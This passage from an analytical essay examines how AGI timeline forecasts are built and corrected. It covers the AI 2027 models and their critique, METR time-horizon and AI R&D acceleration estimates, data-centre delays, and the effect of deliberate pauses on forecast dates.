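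One reader of the essay objected that NVIDIA's sales measure what companies spend on AI, while automation is about what they get out of it, so spending could boom for years without replacing a single worker. Another thought that the growth so far came largely from chip factories switching from other customers to AI companies, which they can do only once. On output, Erdil estimated that each top-end AI chip brought in about $10,000 a year for the AI industry, close to the average income per person worldwide, and that this hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out despite much better models.

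A forecaster with short timelines can accept all of this arithmetic and still reject the forecast, because progress might speed up sharply if AI learns to do AI research long before it can do most other jobs. Earlier revenue figures would not predict this. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, over the next decade, progress in AI software would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power. He thought that experiments would still need chips, and that people who think of a researcher's job as writing code underestimate how hard it is to automate. He also called his arguments on this point "not very strong".

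## Forecasts that extend a trend and then add steps by judgement

Erdil combined the trend in NVIDIA's revenue with an endpoint he estimated himself. Most published AGI dates also combine a measured trend with a judgement, either about where on the trend AGI lies or about what work will remain after the trend ends.

*AI 2027* is a good case to study because its authors published their calculations, paid critics who found mistakes, and have since graded their own predictions. Two of its forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, used two methods to estimate when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, by which they meant an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

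### Benchmarks and gaps

The method they favoured went like this:

1. Extrapolate scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems, to find when models will reach the top.
2. List what a model at the top of RE-Bench might still lack, such as the ability to handle very long tasks, large codebases, or work with no ready feedback.
3. Estimate how many months each of these gaps will take to close, with a range, and add them up.
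4. Shorten the total, because AI will be speeding up the research in the meantime.

The RE-Bench forecast predicts when AI will reach an ordinary benchmark threshold, and the trend in scores is a reasonable guide to that. The list of gaps is much closer to the builder's list of cabinets, tiling and plumbing. There is no chart of how long AI takes to get from working with clear feedback to working with vague feedback, so the forecasters had to imagine the work.

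Imagined steps don't always produce an early date, though. Suppose there are six gaps, each with a median of four months and a two-in-three chance of falling within a factor of 2.7 either way. If companies close them one after another, the median total is nearly three years, not the two years you get by adding the medians, because a gap that runs long adds more time than a short one saves. If companies work on all six at once, the last gap typically closes after about 14 months. Whether the gaps are closed in sequence or in parallel therefore changes the forecast by a factor of about 2.5, which is more than the thesis students' overrun factor of 1.64. Adding the gaps with wide ranges also allows for some of the delay that planners usually forget, so multiplying the total by 1.64 would count part of that delay twice.

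### Extending the time horizon

The other method started from METR's chart. The forecasters set the 80% time horizon at 15 minutes in 2025 and the doubling time at 4.5 months. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work as the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and Lifland chose ten years. They then added a few months for the system to become cheap and fast, and adjusted for AI's help with the research.

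They gave some weight to steady doubling and some to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, *n* doublings take

*T*(1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*) months

With *T* at 4.5 and *r* at 0.9, the total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is, and the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. The table gives the time needed to reach each forecaster's threshold, before the later adjustments.

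| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| A month and a half (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

Choosing the larger threshold delays the forecast by more than two years on the steady curve but only eight months on the accelerating one, so the forecast depends almost entirely on how quickly the doublings shorten. With Lifland's threshold, the forecast is 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and 28 months if each is 15% shorter.

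In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. He objected that the forecasters gave the 10% figure no range and little justification. The curve reaches infinity on a date that doesn't depend on where it starts, so the starting horizon hardly affected the forecast. When someone reran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most common arrival date was still in 2026. Titotal also found that the method fitted past time horizons poorly.

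The forecasters argued that long tasks share skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from a week to a year should be easier than going from an hour to a week. titotal doubted this, writing that an amateur with tutorials can often do a week-long job, while a year-long one tends to need someone with years of experience.

The authors conceded several errors and paid titotal and another critic $500 each. With all the corrections and some improvements of their own, the median from Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The wait from publication to the median date roughly doubled, from 28 months to 55. A forecaster who had doubled the original wait, as if the model were a late project, would have landed near the corrected date, but only by luck, because no project had slipped.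 A single bug accounted for about nine months of the change.

The forecasters defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more than 45% weight. They argued that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. That argument doesn't show when doubling times will start to shorten or by how much.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, replaced this model at the end of 2025. The new model forecast the arrival of the *automated coder*, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It had the same weakness as the old model. In January 2026 METR pointed out that one input, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, could shift the forecast for the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data for choosing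 its value.

The endpoint is no better defined. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs lasting months involve other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do one person's work on a three-year project, given a manager's usual feedback, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that could distinguish these cases. Horizons are also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks.

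### Adjusting the model's answer

Lifland has always used his own judgement as well as his model to set his date. In April 2025 his two methods gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his median was 2030. He explained that the model might rest on confused reasoning, use a poor framework or leave things out, and that other ways of thinking about the question mostly led to later dates. The corrected model gave November 2029, close to his median.

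In January 2026 he again put his median for the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, he moved the model's date a year and a half earlier. The model did not include the possibility that AI would automate chip research and the wider economy, so he thought the progress it forecast after the coding milestone was too slow.

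These adjustments look like Hofstadter's law at the first milestone, where the date moves later, and its opposite at the next, where it moves earlier. They are judgements, and nobody can check their size. But Lifland based the earlier date on something specific that the model left out, which a critic can dispute. His allowance for unknown mistakes is harder for a critic to assess, though his experience with the 2025 model gives it some support.

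### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened by the end of 2025. Overall, the measured quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. AI was speeding up research much less than they had expected.

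A pace of 65% is an overrun factor of 1/0.65, or 1.54. In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that progress would start 32 months after publication and run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The estimated pace has since risen to about 75% in a July note and 70 to 90% by August. The August range gives an overrun factor of 1.1 to 1.4.

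How late the scenario looks also depends on the baseline. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 66% of the pace of the curve the authors originally published, but that curve contained an error. Its growth was 104% as fast as in a typical run of their model.

The year 2027 was not quite the team's forecast either. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing and 2028 by the time they finished. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, they kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year and because it would have been "annoying to change". In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the published timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning and did not generate the scenario's dates. The overrun factor of 1.54 is therefore relative to a scenario that was deliberately on the fast side, and does not directly measure the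 bias in the team's forecasts.

### Shorter dates in 2026

While reality lagged the scenario, the team's forecasts moved earlier. The table gives their medians for the automated coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

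When a planner underestimates the remaining work, the finish date moves later. Kokotajlo's forecast date instead moved about two years earlier in seven months, but Lifland's median for AGI moved later during 2025, from 2031 to 2035.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the April change. METR had switched to its new tasks and tested newer models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

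If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a fifth of its 12-hour figure, or 2.4 hours, a three-year horizon was 11.3 doublings away. By a rough calculation, the shorter doubling time then brings the forecast forward by 17 months, and the lower threshold brings it forward by another six. Most of the change therefore comes from the measured trend, and a modest part comes from judgement. Even with both changes, steady doubling would not reach the threshold until 2029, so Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date also depended on progress accelerating.

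By August the team wanted a measure with a clearer endpoint. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated the gain above 1:

wait = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the present uplift, *U* is the uplift an automated coder would give, and *D* is the time in which the gain doubles. Kokotajlo estimated *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *D* at five months. The wait for an automated coder is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. If *U* is 32 instead, as in the team's full model, the date moves only three and a half months later, whereas the choice of threshold on METR's chart could move it by years.

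The main uncertainty is now the present uplift, which is hard to measure. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 4, with the gain doubling every 3.6 months, the formula gives June 2027. Starting from 1.04, with Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, it gives April 2030.

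The August dates were close whether the team used time horizons, uplift or AI companies' revenue. This is mildly encouraging, but the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods and fed them into the same model. Their ranges were still very wide. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, with a 10% chance of a later date.

### METR's estimate at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the team's forecasts more than anything else that year. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. METR was confident that faster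 growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives about the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. They calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive.

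All of them now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down much. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The simplest of their new methods extends the recent growth in *research taste*, the ability to choose which ideas and experiments to pursue, and gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating what Anthropic's staff say about their own speed gives mid-2028. Among the runs of the team's full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

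Keeping only the matching runs treats a very uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up this large. She thinks METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should raise her probability to about 14%, not 100%. The team can answer that the model was bad because it gave 4% to something that happened, so its 4% should carry little weight. They looked for what had gone wrong with it but reached no firm conclusion.

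Cotra (2026), who did not take part in the study, thinks the estimate implies that researchers' labour has sped up perhaps tenfold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* explains that capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two and a half to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. She uses two to three to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives four to nine. She raises this to perhaps ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

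Anthropic's staff reported a figure of about 12 in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Kokotajlo's August estimate for coding alone was 2. Either the August estimate was far too low, or AI hasn't doubled Anthropic's progress, or the formula linking the two is wrong.

The size of the acceleration also depends on how METR measured it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in the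 rate, so the steeper trend depends on including Anthropic's unreleased models.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he also accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check. Naam's figures on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google suggest much slower progress in reliable, unsupervised work. METR heard that AI at Anthropic mainly assists researchers and does little research entirely on its own, which is compatible with Naam's figures.

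### Data centres, power and chips

A capability trend has no schedule, but it depends partly on data centres, power connections and chips, which have planned delivery dates. Flyvbjerg's records of late projects apply directly to the part of an AGI forecast that relies on those dates.

Some data centres have already run late. In November 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer was behind on a site. A month later Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed completion of some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle replied that every site it needed for its contract was on track.

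The effect on capability is smaller than the length of the delay suggests. Cotra's figures for algorithms imply that training compute has supplied between a third and a half of past growth in capability. Suppose a company plans to triple its computing power in one year, but a third of the new capacity arrives a year late. At the end of the first year it has 2.33 times its old capacity instead of 3 times, which puts it about 2.7 months behind its planned growth in compute. Its models would fall behind by about a month, or somewhat more because the shortage also slows experiments.

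A lasting slowdown in compute growth would matter more. If training compute grew half as fast from now on, capability would grow 17 to 25% more slowly. A time horizon that doubles every four months would then double about every five, and growing from 12 hours to a working month would take 18 to 20 months instead of 15. Lifland and Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment in February because they expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly. Their forecast period between automated coding and superintelligence moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

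The trend's slope already includes ordinary construction delays, so a forecaster should adjust for data-centre delays only if she expects them to get worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that compute growth was mostly on pace through 2025, though they doubted that any company had yet done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

Spending can also make a trend look too steep for a while. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested in May 2026 that Mythos Preview's scores might be due to an unusually large jump in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. *metr time horizons now 10x year* argues more broadly that progress comes largely from companies buying more chips, and considers a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. A rise in time horizon from about 12 hours in February to about 40 in November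 is a doubling roughly every five months, although METR changed its tasks in between. METR found that compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, which is evidence against a purely temporary boost there, but METR saw only one company's accounts.

### Deliberate pauses

A pause can delay AGI even if every project stays on schedule and the trend continues. The AI Futures Project's forecasts deliberately exclude this possibility. The August dates assume that developers move as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same November post, the team urged the industry to pause.

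Quoting those dates without the condition changes the forecast. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%, so arrival by then goes from likely to unlikely without any change in beliefs about the technology.

Calls to slow down have so far had little visible effect on measured progress. In September, Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, but METR, working inside Anthropic at the time, found that progress had doubled. Researchers can also work around a short pause at one company, as OpenAI's researchers mostly did when it restricted its Astra models. A pause kept by every leading developer could have a larger effect, but the past trend can't be used to estimate how long one might last.

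The chance of a pause probably also rises with capability, because governments and companies are more likely to stop if a system does something alarming, and more capable systems have more ways to do so. A forecaster should therefore expect the risk to be greatest near the end of the route to AGI, when the trend alone predicts the fastest progress.

### Matching corrections to components

A forecaster can split a date into its parts and correct each one using evidence about that kind of error.

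| Part of the forecast | Correction |
|---|---|
| Measured trend | No allowance for lateness. Widen the range using the trend's past errors, and try other measurement periods |
| Chosen endpoint | Show the dates that other reasonable endpoints give |
| Steps estimated by imagining the work | Multiply by the overrun factor of similar past estimates |
| Construction and supply | Correct the building schedule, then work out the effect on growth in compute |
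| Deliberate pause | Give it a separate probability and length |

For example, the simplest November extrapolation puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as late as September 2027, ten months after the post. If progress is running at 1.4 times the old rate instead of twice that rate, the wait becomes about 14 months. This correction applies to the trend and uses METR's own alternative figure.

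The endpoint is the level of research taste at which a company would give up its human researchers. Nobody has observed that level, so the forecaster has to imagine the work involved and might guess at an extra six months for skills the extrapolation doesn't capture, such as designing evaluations, which METR's staff found models did badly. If progress runs at 75% of the expected pace, as the July grading of *AI 2027* found, the six months become eight.

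She adds nothing for data centres, since METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident of that. Halving the growth of training compute would add about a month here, because at twice the old pace most of the growth comes from algorithms. The total is 18 to 22 months, or May to September 2028.

Finally, she estimates a 25% chance of a pause that lasts well beyond those dates. If her estimate without a pause has a two-in-three chance of being right to within a factor of 1.65, her overall median moves to between September 2028 and February 2029.

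Multiplying the original ten months by 1.64 would have given March 2028, which is earlier than any of these dates. So splitting the forecast into parts doesn't protect an early date, and it makes the forecast easier to revise. If METR's next measurement confirms that progress has doubled, she can remove the four months she added to the trend and keep the rest.
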